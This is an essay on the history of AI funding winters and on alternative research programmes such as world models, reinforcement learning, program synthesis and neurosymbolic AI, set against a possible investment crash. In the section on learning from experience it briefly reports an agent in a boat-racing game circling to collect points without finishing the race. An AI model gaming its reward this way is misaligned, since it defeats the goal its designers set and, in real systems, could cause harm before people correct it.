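Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review artificial intelligence research. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his review as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. John McCarthy wrote in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that it was meant to help the Council decide on funding applications. Haigh writes more bluntly that the Council wanted grounds for withdrawing support from Donald Michie's lab at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Michie's comments appeared in the same volume as the review,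 the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill supported industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but he opposed funding attempts to unite them in a new science of machine intelligence. British funding for AI, mainly robotics, fell after his report appeared in 1973.

The US Congress required military research money to serve military needs, through the Mansfield Amendment in the Pentagon's 1970 budget and a similar limit on ARPA in 1973. After that, ARPA attached more conditions to its grants. Other fields suffered too, because growth in American science funding had been slowing since about 1965.

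Most AI researchers kept working through the funding cuts of the 1970s. SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out and 3,500 by mid-1978. Haigh concludes that the first AI winter never happened. Membership is a better measure of interest than of funding, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with a collapse. ARPA had only ever given large grants to a few labs, so researchers elsewhere had little to lose when it became stricter.

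### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

One approach did nearly disappear. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, later at Cornell University, built the perceptron, an early neural network with one layer of adjustable weights. A unit in such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it should fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights a and b and threshold t, it has to satisfy

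a > t, b > t, 0 ≤ t and a + b ≤ t

The first two conditions make a + b greater than 2t, and 2t is at least t because t isn't negative. The unit therefore also fires when both inputs are on, and no choice of weights can prevent it.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved more general limits on single-layer networks in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Adding a second layer removes these limits, but nobody then had a good way to train one. Many readers thought the book showed that neural networks were useless in general, which Minsky and Papert suspected but had not proved.

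Funding for neural networks was already running short before 1969, when Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, the book popularly blamed for killing the field. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had given up neural networks when its money ran out in 1966. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had been failing to attract more money well before 1969. Denicoff said his office could provide about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. A Cornell colleague remembered Rosenblatt having hundreds of thousands of dollars a year at one point, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

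A few people kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, including Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Many of them worked closer to psychology and neuroscience than to AI, in fields where researchers had their own reasons to study networks of neurons. These people probably depended more on university posts than on large grants. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, which had built some of the early networks, kept going by applying adaptive methods to signal processing.

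In 1979 Hinton and Anderson organised a small meeting in San Diego for people who didn't know they were doing similar work, and a research group formed at the university there two years later. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published an article in *Nature* on back-propagation, a way to train networks with several layers. It compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next example. Labs still use back-propagation to train language models.

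Olazaran reports one count in which the field grew from 200 researchers to 1,200 in the surge that followed. Widrow heard a speaker at a 1986 conference in Utah credit him with work from 1963. Nobody there recognised him, so he raised his hand and introduced himself.

Large-scale funding came after the results. A DARPA study directed by Widrow led to a 1988 proposal for $390 million over eight years. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, about $14 million a year instead of the proposed $49 million. Researchers had worked on the idea for nearly two decades with little money, and then convinced the agency that had once ignored it.

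### The late 1980s

The second winter was much worse for AI as a whole. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford claimed that a few hundred carefully chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. The standard success story was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to work out which parts a customer's order needed. XCON started with 480 rules, and DEC said that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM.

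This time both companies and governments funded AI. Start-ups sold tools for building expert systems, and two MIT spin-offs sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, then the main AI programming language. In 1981 Japan launched its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $850 million programme whose goals included computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that the United States would lose the computer industry to Japan unless it spent heavily too. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and Britain launched the Alvey programme.

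There are two common explanations of what failed. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* blames specialised hardware, which couldn't compete with cheap desktop computers. Haigh puts more weight on upkeep, because firms that bought a system to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems.

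The hardware explanation accounts well for the Lisp machines, but not for why expert systems failed to thrive on cheaper computers. Relational databases also came from research labs, mainly at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, and became a huge business on ordinary machines. Upkeep explains the difference better. DEC's staff may have been worth the money, since 59 people at $200,000 each would have cost less than a third of the savings that DEC claimed. But few firms were as large as DEC or could find enough specialists.

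DARPA abandoned its main self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money from AI towards high-performance computing. Investors stopped funding AI start-ups, and most of the Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s. Japan's project ended at about the same time without reaching its original goals. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and didn't recover until the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM.

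Drew McDermott of Yale University had described much of this in 1984 as a worst case. He imagined start-ups failing, governments and large companies losing interest, and researchers hurriedly renaming their projects.

### Work under other names

Many researchers renamed their projects, and some had never called their work AI. During the 1970s IBM hoped speech recognition would give customers a reason to buy its mainframes. IBM's group, led by Fred Jelinek, counted how often words followed one another in a large body of text, whereas earlier systems had relied on hand-written knowledge about language.

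For example, "right" and "write" sound the same. If "right" follows "turn" 1,000 times in the training text and "write" follows it once, a system that has just recognized "turn" should choose "right". It can do this using only the counts, without a definition of "turn". IBM got much of its text from an antitrust case, for which it had transcribed 100 million words of legal documents.

By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. Computers then became cheap enough to make the method practical. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research, and by the end of the decade a home computer could take dictation. Those later advances came during the AI winter, but they built on early work that IBM had funded from its profitable computer business.

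The American telephone company AT&T similarly supported neural networks through its research arm, Bell Labs. Researchers there trained the networks to read handwritten digits, at first using ZIP codes from the Postal Service. By 1996 a version was reading cheques in commercial machines. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio helped build it.

Public research also survived the cuts. Haigh has found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI staff left in large numbers. Grants did become harder to get, which hurt students and young researchers. At the University of California, Los Angeles, Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which update the probabilities of connected beliefs as new evidence arrives. Later self-driving cars drew on DARPA-funded work from the Navlab project at Carnegie Mellon University, even though DARPA's own vehicle had failed.

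Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in the late 1980s, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in missile defence. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which draws on government money and private donations, supported him there. In 2004 it began a programme on neural networks under his leadership, with LeCun and Bengio among its members. CIFAR mainly gave researchers time and a reason to meet when few others wanted to fund the subject.

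Eight years later, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won the ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs. Their network, AlexNet, easily beat programs that other teams had refined for years, and set off the investment boom that led to today's frontier models.

Patient funding preceded the result, but it wasn't enough by itself. AlexNet also needed a very large collection of labelled photographs and cheap graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed mainly for video games. Terrence Sejnowski, another neural network researcher, estimated in 1987 that the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years. At that rate, a fixed budget bought 10,000 times as much computing in 1986 as in 1966.

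So the cuts of the 1960s may have done little harm. Marshall Yovits, who had overseen Rosenblatt's grants, thought a larger perceptron would have been pointless with the technology of the time. If he was right, research on neural networks could wait because other industries were paying for the computers it needed. A crash now could be different, since AI companies are among the largest buyers of the most advanced chips. It would leave less money for better hardware, so computing might get cheaper more slowly while researchers waited.

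### Track, fibre and chips

People who expect a crash to leave something useful behind often point to railways and telecoms. British railway shares peaked in 1845 and lost about two-thirds of their value over the next five years. Companies built only about two-thirds of the lines Parliament authorised, but those lines carried passengers and coal for generations, and trains still run on some of them.

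Telecoms investors also lost money. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. A Singaporean company later bought a majority of the business for $250 million. The cables kept working, and the new owner could charge much less to use them because it had paid so little.

Owners can improve track and fibre without replacing them. A railway can run better locomotives on old track, and a telecoms company can send more data through an old cable by changing the equipment at its ends. Owners can't improve a chip this way because the parts that become outdated are its own circuits.

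Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. If that equipment lasts six years, only the building and the power infrastructure are left after ten. They could still be valuable to a new owner willing to buy new chips, who would avoid a long wait for an electricity connection.

If funding collapsed, bankrupt owners might sell or rent out chips very cheaply, which could greatly help academic AI research for a few years. But neural networks took 20 years to recover after SRI's money ran out. Chips last six years, so a lab would have to replace them three times in a slump that long. Published methods and trained researchers last longer, and they carried AI through its earlier winters. Open-weight models would survive too, although they would gradually become dated.

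### What the history leaves out

The recoveries took a long time, even for the approaches that eventually succeeded.

| | Setback | Recovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | American funding dries up after a critical report, 1966 | IBM's statistical systems, late 1980s | About 20 years |
| Neural networks | SRI's funding runs out, 1966 | Back-propagation, 1986 | 20 years |
| Neural networks again | Interest fades, mid-to-late 1990s | AlexNet, 2012 | About 15 years |
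| AI conferences | Attendance peaks, 1986 | Attendance recovers, early 2010s | About 25 years |

A researcher who lost a grant at 35 might have been close to retirement before the subject became fashionable again.

The table also has a serious selection problem. Its first three rows are there because the research came back. If funders abandoned 20 approaches and only one later succeeded, a history of that one would make patience look wise and hardly mention the other 19. Artificial life, which tried to evolve self-reproducing programs, attracted great interest in the early 1990s but then faded as a general science. Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, has continued since the 1980s and contains 30 million rules, but it never became the general intelligence its founder hoped for.

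Denicoff had seen this problem as a funder. He told Olazaran that researchers had often assured him that one more year or one more million dollars would have been enough. He also believed that a programme makes 80% or 90% of its progress in its first few years. Neural networks are a major exception, but he may well have been right about most other programmes.

The selection can also hide losses. If a good idea was abandoned because its last supporter couldn't get a job, nobody would know to include it in the history. So we can't tell from the successes how much useful research the winters destroyed or how much useless research they ended.

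Participants' accounts are also biased, because the story changed with the fortunes of the people in it. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved limits on simple networks but offered only a judgement about more complex ones. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the rise of rule-based AI turned this into an official history in which neural networks had been shown not to work. Researchers rewrote that history after interest in neural networks revived. Minsky boasted in 1981 that the book had stopped papers on perceptrons, but in 1988 he joked to a neural network conference that everyone seemed to think he was the devil. Papert (1988) complained that the new version cast him in a romantic story with echoes of a fairy tale.

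Earlier winters are also a poor guide because much more money is now involved. Japan's Fifth Generation project was one of the largest AI programmes of its day. The $750 billion that hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 is nearly 900 times the project's ten-year budget, or roughly 250 times after adjusting for inflation. In 1975 a sympathetic department could support a neural network researcher with a salary and some computer time. No university could fund a $500 million training run that way, so a future winter would hurt research that depends on scale much more than research that needs only a small grant.

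## The other research programmes and how they work

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he says, the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted by Transformer. Researchers who share his view have raised billions of dollars for other approaches. Some want machines to predict what happens in the physical world, and others want them to learn by trial and error, write short programs, or combine neural networks with explicit rules.

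### World models

Yann LeCun wants to build world models, which predict how a scene will change, especially in response to a machine's actions. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end. A teenager can learn to drive with about 50 hours of practice, while a language model trained on every driving manual in existence still can't drive, and LeCun takes such gaps as a sign that text is the wrong starting point.

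Suppose a camera films a ball rolling across a lawn. To predict the video's pixels, a model has to predict where every blade of grass will be, which is impossible and useless. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), instead predicts an abstract description of the scene, which can include the ball's path and leave out the grass.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and minimised

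error = | P(E(visible parts)) − E′(whole clip) |

where E is an encoder, a network that turns each small block of video into a list of numbers, and P is a network that predicts the lists for the hidden blocks. E′ is a slowly updated copy of E. Without some such precaution, E could reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same numbers. Training adjusts E and P to match the copy, but doesn't adjust the copy to match them.

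The model doesn't learn from this training what a robot's movements do. So Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This predictor, which is used to control a robot, takes the current view, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and outputs a description of the next view.

1. A person supplies a photograph of the finished task, and the encoder turns it into numbers.
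2. The system tries 800 possible movements in the model and predicts the result of each.
3. It keeps the movements whose results come closest to the photograph, tries new ones similar to them, and repeats this for ten rounds.
4. The robot makes the best movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

The robots were in two labs that did not appear in the training data. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. Cosmos, which generates video, never succeeded at this task in the one lab that tested it. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for the JEPA model.

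Those results come from about 20 trials for each object. To help the robots with the pick-and-place task, Assran and colleagues gave them two extra photographs of intermediate steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removed the intermediate photographs and trained much larger predictors, with up to 8 billion parameters, on data from 12 kinds of robot. It also tested two models that follow written instructions.

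| Success rate on a real robot | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues warn against a direct comparison, because the models were given different instructions and trained differently. The low scores on lifting may only mean that the word "lift" was rare in the data used to tune the other two models. The table is better evidence that world models can control a robot than that they do it best.

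RoboJEPA's more important result is a scaling law. Its prediction error follows

L = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is training compute, E is a floor (not the encoder) and the other letters are constants. Zholus and colleagues fitted this to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the errors of the larger ones well. No model could push an object towards a target until its training compute reached about 10^22 operations. So at least one branch of LeCun's programme needs scale too, though it still operates at a much smaller one.

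The largest run used 9.5 × 10^22 operations, about a sixth of what Chinchilla used. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, the run would cost about $165,000, roughly 3,000 times less than a frontier training run. More compute alone would not have helped much, because the fitted curves show that the models were close to the lowest error they could reach with their data and training method. Training them to predict further ahead lowered that limit. More data would probably help too, but video of people doing ordinary tasks is scarcer than text, and start-ups are paying people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

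Sceptics reply that language models may learn world models anyway. In one experiment described by Transformer, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found a representation of the board inside it. Supporters of LeCun can point to a later experiment, in which a model gave nearly perfect driving directions for New York but its internal map was full of impossible routes. Such a model may give bad directions once a road closes. The two experiments show that predicting the next token can produce a world model, but doesn't reliably produce a good one.

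LeCun intends world models to replace large language models, but so far people mostly combine the two. *JEPA-ICL* (2026) joins one of Meta's JEPA encoders to Qwen3-VL, an existing image and text model, to control robots. Assran and colleagues also connected their encoder to a language model, and the combination scored 84% on a test of questions about videos. LeCun and several colleagues built VL-JEPA, which applies the JEPA design to images and text together. It has 1.6 billion parameters, and LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that it performs about as well as the best conventional models with 2 billion while needing 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. However, nobody has yet shown that a JEPA can replace a frontier model at writing code or answering a legal question.

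### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton object more to what language models learn from than to their design. They argue that a system that imitates people will struggle to discover what no person knows. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from the results of their own actions.

The method is reinforcement learning. An agent observes its situation, acts and sometimes receives a reward. Training makes the actions that led to rewards more likely. Silver's best-known example is AlphaZero, a program he and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*.

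AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess but no human games. Its input is a position, and its network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program explores several hundred continuations. This search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network has something to learn from even when it plays against itself. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

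error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

where v is the predicted result and z is the actual one, p is the network's probability for each move and π is the share of the search devoted to it. If the network predicts 0.2 and goes on to win, the first part of the error is 0.64. The second part is smallest when the network chooses moves as the search did. A better network then makes the next search better.

AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours of training. This was expensive, since DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. It won 155, lost six and drew the rest.

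Chess suits this method unusually well, because a computer can play millions of games a day and the rules determine who won. Silver and Sutton want to extend it to agents that act over months or years and get their rewards from measurements of the world. A fitness agent, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. But if each plan takes 12 weeks to test, the agent can try only about four a year, one after another. Waymo's self-driving cars have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, and still make strange mistakes.

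Rewards are also easy to get wrong. In an early OpenAI experiment, an agent steered a boat in a racing game that gave points for hitting targets. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Silver and Sutton reply that people can correct a reward as they see its effects. For example, a user who is getting fitter but feels miserable can say so, and the reward can be adjusted. This works for mistakes that people notice in time, but an agent running a power grid might cause harm before anyone can correct it.

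The essay's strongest recent example, AlphaProof, combines both kinds of data. This DeepMind system, which proves theorems in Lean, started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error. Lean checks each proof, so it is hard for the system to earn a reward with an invalid one. Crouse (2025) notes in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* that the essay builds on this project.

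Developers train language models with a version of the same method. The Chinese lab DeepSeek rewarded one of its pre-trained models for correct answers, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The model learned this reasoning through rewards, but it could already read the questions because it had been trained on text.

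Silver wants to train an agent without human text, so that it learns even its basic knowledge for itself. In principle, this makes his programme the most complete replacement for language models of the four. But when he launched Ineffable Intelligence, his London company, he wrote that other kinds of AI are "in good hands", which suggests that he expects language models to continue alongside his own approach. That approach has so far been shown to work in games, simulations and other tasks with clear rewards. In most other fields, reinforcement learning currently works best as an addition to a language model.

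A shortage of compute would probably not help this programme. Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson", as summarised in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, is that the biggest advances have come from machines with massive compute and little built-in human knowledge. Ineffable plans to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips on Google Cloud, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). If it succeeds, it will compete with the labs for the same hardware.

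### Program synthesis and tiny networks

François Chollet, a former Google researcher, argues that the field has been measuring skill at particular tasks when it should measure intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at any one task, so Chollet designed the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1, which need little knowledge but each follow a different rule.

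Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. For example, the second grid in each pair might be a copy of the first with every enclosed area filled in yellow. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, uses the same format with harder rules.

Program synthesis treats this as a search for a short program that turns the first grid in each example into the second. The program can then be run on the new grid, and people can read it. The search is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 100 basic operations, there are 10 billion programs of five steps. But if a neural network can narrow each step to five likely operations, only 3,125 are left. Ndea, the company that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop in 2025, works on combining search with this kind of neural guidance.

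A large language model can provide the intuition. In 2024, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This method, which depended on both the search and the large model, solved about half of a public set of puzzles, far more than the model could by answering directly.

The Tiny Recursive Model doesn't need one. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung described it in *Less is More* (2025). It has 7 million parameters and writes no program. It starts with a rough answer and improves it repeatedly, using the same two-layer network each time:

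z ← f(x, y, z), six times, then y ← f(y, z)

Here x is the puzzle, y is the current answer and z is a set of numerical working notes. The model runs this cycle three times, compares its answer with the correct one during training, and then continues from where it stopped, for up to 16 rounds. Each round amounts to 42 layers of calculation, although the model stores only two. A small network can therefore do a long calculation without having many parameters.

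| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 671 billion | 16% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Not published | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Not published | 98% | 77% |

The first three rows, from Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper, caused a good deal of excitement in late 2025 because a network about 100,000 times smaller than DeepSeek's had beaten it. The advantage over frontier models was brief, as the last row shows. The rows use different sets of puzzles, and the tiny model scored somewhat lower on the ARC Prize Foundation's hidden ones, at about 40% and 6%.

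The tiny model is also a less general puzzle solver than the table suggests. It trains on the example pairs from the puzzles it will face, in about 1,000 rotated and recoloured versions of each, so it needs further training before it can attempt a new puzzle. It also can't read text. Training takes about three days on four of Nvidia's H100 chips, which costs around $720 at $2.50 per chip-hour. For a narrow problem with clear answers, that is very cheap, and a university department could afford to repeat the training every week.

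The tiny model cost about $2 a puzzle, including training, when the foundation tested it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for 52 cents each. That price excludes Gemini's enormous training cost, but Google spreads that cost over everything else customers do with the model.

Chollet's critics can fairly say that large models passed the test he built of what they lacked. His supporters reply that the labs passed it by adopting his approach. When OpenAI's o3 made the first big jump on ARC-AGI-1, in December 2024, Chollet suggested that it was searching through possible chains of reasoning, much as a program synthesiser searches through possible programs. The labs may also have trained on many similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that a Gemini 3 model referred to the puzzles' colours correctly even though its prompt contained only numbers.

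Both replies are plausible. They support Chollet's view that scaling pre-training was not enough, but they don't help the case for tiny networks as a replacement for large models. Tiny networks can replace large models on narrow tasks. Program search is most useful as an addition to large models, and the compute it needs ranges from almost nothing to thousands of model answers per puzzle, depending on how good the first guesses are.

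### Neural networks with explicit rules

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has argued for years that neural networks generalise unreliably and should be combined with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules. A neural network trained to multiply short numbers may fail on longer ones, but a symbolic program that can multiply two-digit numbers can also multiply 20-digit numbers, because it applies the same rule to both.

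In March 2022 Marcus published "Deep learning is hitting a wall". LeCun, then at Meta, replied that AI was not hitting a wall. LeCun now also criticises scaling, but he wants a different kind of neural network rather than the rules Marcus favours.

Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, also argued on economic grounds that the labs competed on price because they all built models in nearly the same way, and that the models stayed too unreliable to justify high prices. He expected many companies never to recover their investments. He also doubted that longer reasoning would help much beyond mathematics and programming, where developers can generate any number of checkable examples. His financial warning still looks reasonable for some companies, but his description of the technology is out of date because frontier models have since improved a great deal,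 partly through longer reasoning.

AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), combines a symbolic engine with a language model. It takes a geometry problem written in a formal language and produces a proof that people can check. The engine derives everything that follows from the given facts. If that doesn't reach the conclusion, the language model adds a point or line, and the engine runs again.

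Suppose the problem is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides, AB and AC, has equal angles at B and C. The language model might suggest adding D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then show that the three sides of triangle ABD match those of triangle ACD, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. The engine had no rule for deciding which point to add. A bad suggestion from the language model can't make the proof invalid, because the engine accepts only valid steps.

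AlphaGeometry's language model had 151 million parameters and learned from 100 million computer-generated examples. The full system solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The engine alone solved 14, and the best earlier program solved 10. An average gold medallist would have solved about 26.

An improved AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Gemini, a general model, did better than these specialised systems. It solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours, working entirely in ordinary language and without a symbolic engine to check its steps.

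This is the most serious objection to neurosymbolic AI as a separate programme. Defenders of the programme can reply that formal checking is still worth having, because experts can easily read the proofs from a six-problem competition but not thousands of them. A symbolic checker is less help in fields without formal rules. For example, nobody can write a program that verifies whether a marketing plan is sound.

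Businesses have many problems whose solutions can be clearly tested. Tech.eu's *Ex-DeepMind researchers get Nvidia and Plural backing for UK AI startup Hiverge* (2026) describes how Hiverge's AI agents propose algorithms, test them and keep the best. Airbus has used these agents to improve image planning for its observation satellites. Hiverge can use language models from any developer, and may assign one to direct the work and others to carry it out. Two of Hiverge's founders worked on FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system in which a language model wrote programs and an ordinary program scored them.

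Yuan Cao, co-founder of Unreasonable Labs, thinks only a system with concepts it can revise will produce truly new ideas. He compares a language model to a very dense net that always has some small holes. The company says its platform designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Two journalists from Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, and its design looked similar to them. They aren't engineers, so this doesn't show that the designs were equally good. However, scientists had already been publishing on such structures for decades.

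A neurosymbolic system is, by definition, a neural network with a symbolic part added. The symbolic part usually needs little compute compared with a frontier training run, and the neural part can be small if the field is narrow. Marcus now counts a language model that writes and runs code as neurosymbolic, which seems fair, since the code follows explicit rules. But then the labs have been building neurosymbolic systems for years, so it is hard to call the approach an alternative to what they do.

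### What large models can absorb

The labs have therefore adopted much of what critics of pure scaling recommended. They use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, let them try several solutions, and give them tools that run code. Transformer reports that OpenAI has also hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs. Sutskever is right that new ideas have become more important, and his phrase about big computers suggests he expects researchers to test those ideas at scale.

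The results on ARC-AGI-3 are the clearest recent case of large models catching up. The test replaces the earlier grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to learn the goal and what each action does. This is close to what Silver and Sutton mean by learning from experience. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

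In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own method for managing what the model keeps in its working text, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation treats the lower figure as the one to compare with other models. The 37-point gap comes from ordinary software around the model, which gives some support to the view that scale isn't everything. Even so, people who cited ARC-AGI-3 in the spring as proof that large models can't adapt to the unfamiliar can no longer use it as evidence.

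We can't tell from a benchmark score whether a model has learned in Silver and Sutton's sense. A language model can note events from a game in its working text and use them later in the same game, but its weights normally stay the same. An agent that learned from years of experience would have to keep what it learned. That ability looks harder to add to an existing model than a code interpreter or a new kind of reward.

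World models might be hard for the labs to absorb too, because they depend on data the labs have not collected in comparable amounts. But Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all have their own world-model projects. Google's Genie 3 generates environments in which an agent can move around for a few minutes. If JEPA worked much better than video models like Genie 3, the labs could copy it quickly, since Zholus and colleagues have released their trained models and code.

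The labs have a good record of adopting methods that can be added to a pre-trained model. They have hardly any record yet with methods that would make pre-training on text unnecessary, and no one has produced such a method that works across many kinds of task.

### Money raised

The new companies have raised a great deal of money for research groups that mostly have little to sell.

| Company | Programme | Reported funding | Valuation |
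|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience | $1.1 billion | $5 billion |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion before the investment |
| World Labs | World models | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million | $1.45 billion |
| Hiverge | Language models with search | $45 million | Not reported |
| Unreasonable Labs | Neurosymbolic | $13.5 million | Not reported |

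Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports the size of the company's seed round. The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* called it the largest in European history. Ineffable broke that record in April 2026, according to Kahn's (2026) *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. AMI Labs started with about a dozen employees. In September, its co-founder Michael Rabbat said it was still doing research and had no products to announce, as Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports.

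The table adds up to about $3.5 billion, about as much as the hyperscalers plan to spend every two days in 2026. But research groups need different amounts. At the price estimated above, $1 billion would pay for about 6,000 training runs the size of RoboJEPA's largest, but only two frontier runs. AMI Labs can therefore pay for many failed experiments as long as they stay small. Silver's company may be able to pay for fewer if learning from experience needs as much compute as Sutton's lesson suggests.

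Other new companies fit the four programmes less neatly. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and has revealed very little about its methods. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop in December 2026, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026). He wants AI agents to propose experiments, run them and learn from the results, starting with AI research. LeCun is among the investors. PYMNTS's *DeepMind Alumni Draw Investors Beyond Large Language Models* reports that Thore Graepel, who worked on AlphaGo, was seeking tens of millions of dollars in September for a company called Metis Reasoning.

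Much of this money comes from companies that profit from scaling. Nvidia has invested in AMI Labs and Hiverge, and is also a Hiverge customer. Alphabet has invested in Discovery Loop. World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li, announced in September that it had agreed to become part of the chipmaker AMD, partly to get "closer to the hardware", and that it expected to complete the deal by the end of the year (World Labs, 2026).

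## Whether research would continue after a crash

Nvidia, AMD and Alphabet profit from large models and also invest in companies that hope to replace those models, so a crash would hurt some of these companies' investors. But research needs people, chips and tools as well as money, and some of these depend less than others on the success of large models.

### Money

Most of the new research companies depend on venture capital, most of which now goes to AI. The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) reports that AI firms raised $258.7 billion of the $427.1 billion invested in all start-ups in 2025. That share of 61% was up from 30% in 2022. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), which uses data from the research firm CB Insights, reports that AI companies received $495.5 billion of the $698.3 billion invested in the first nine months of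 2026, or 71%. OpenAI and Anthropic alone raised $227 billion.

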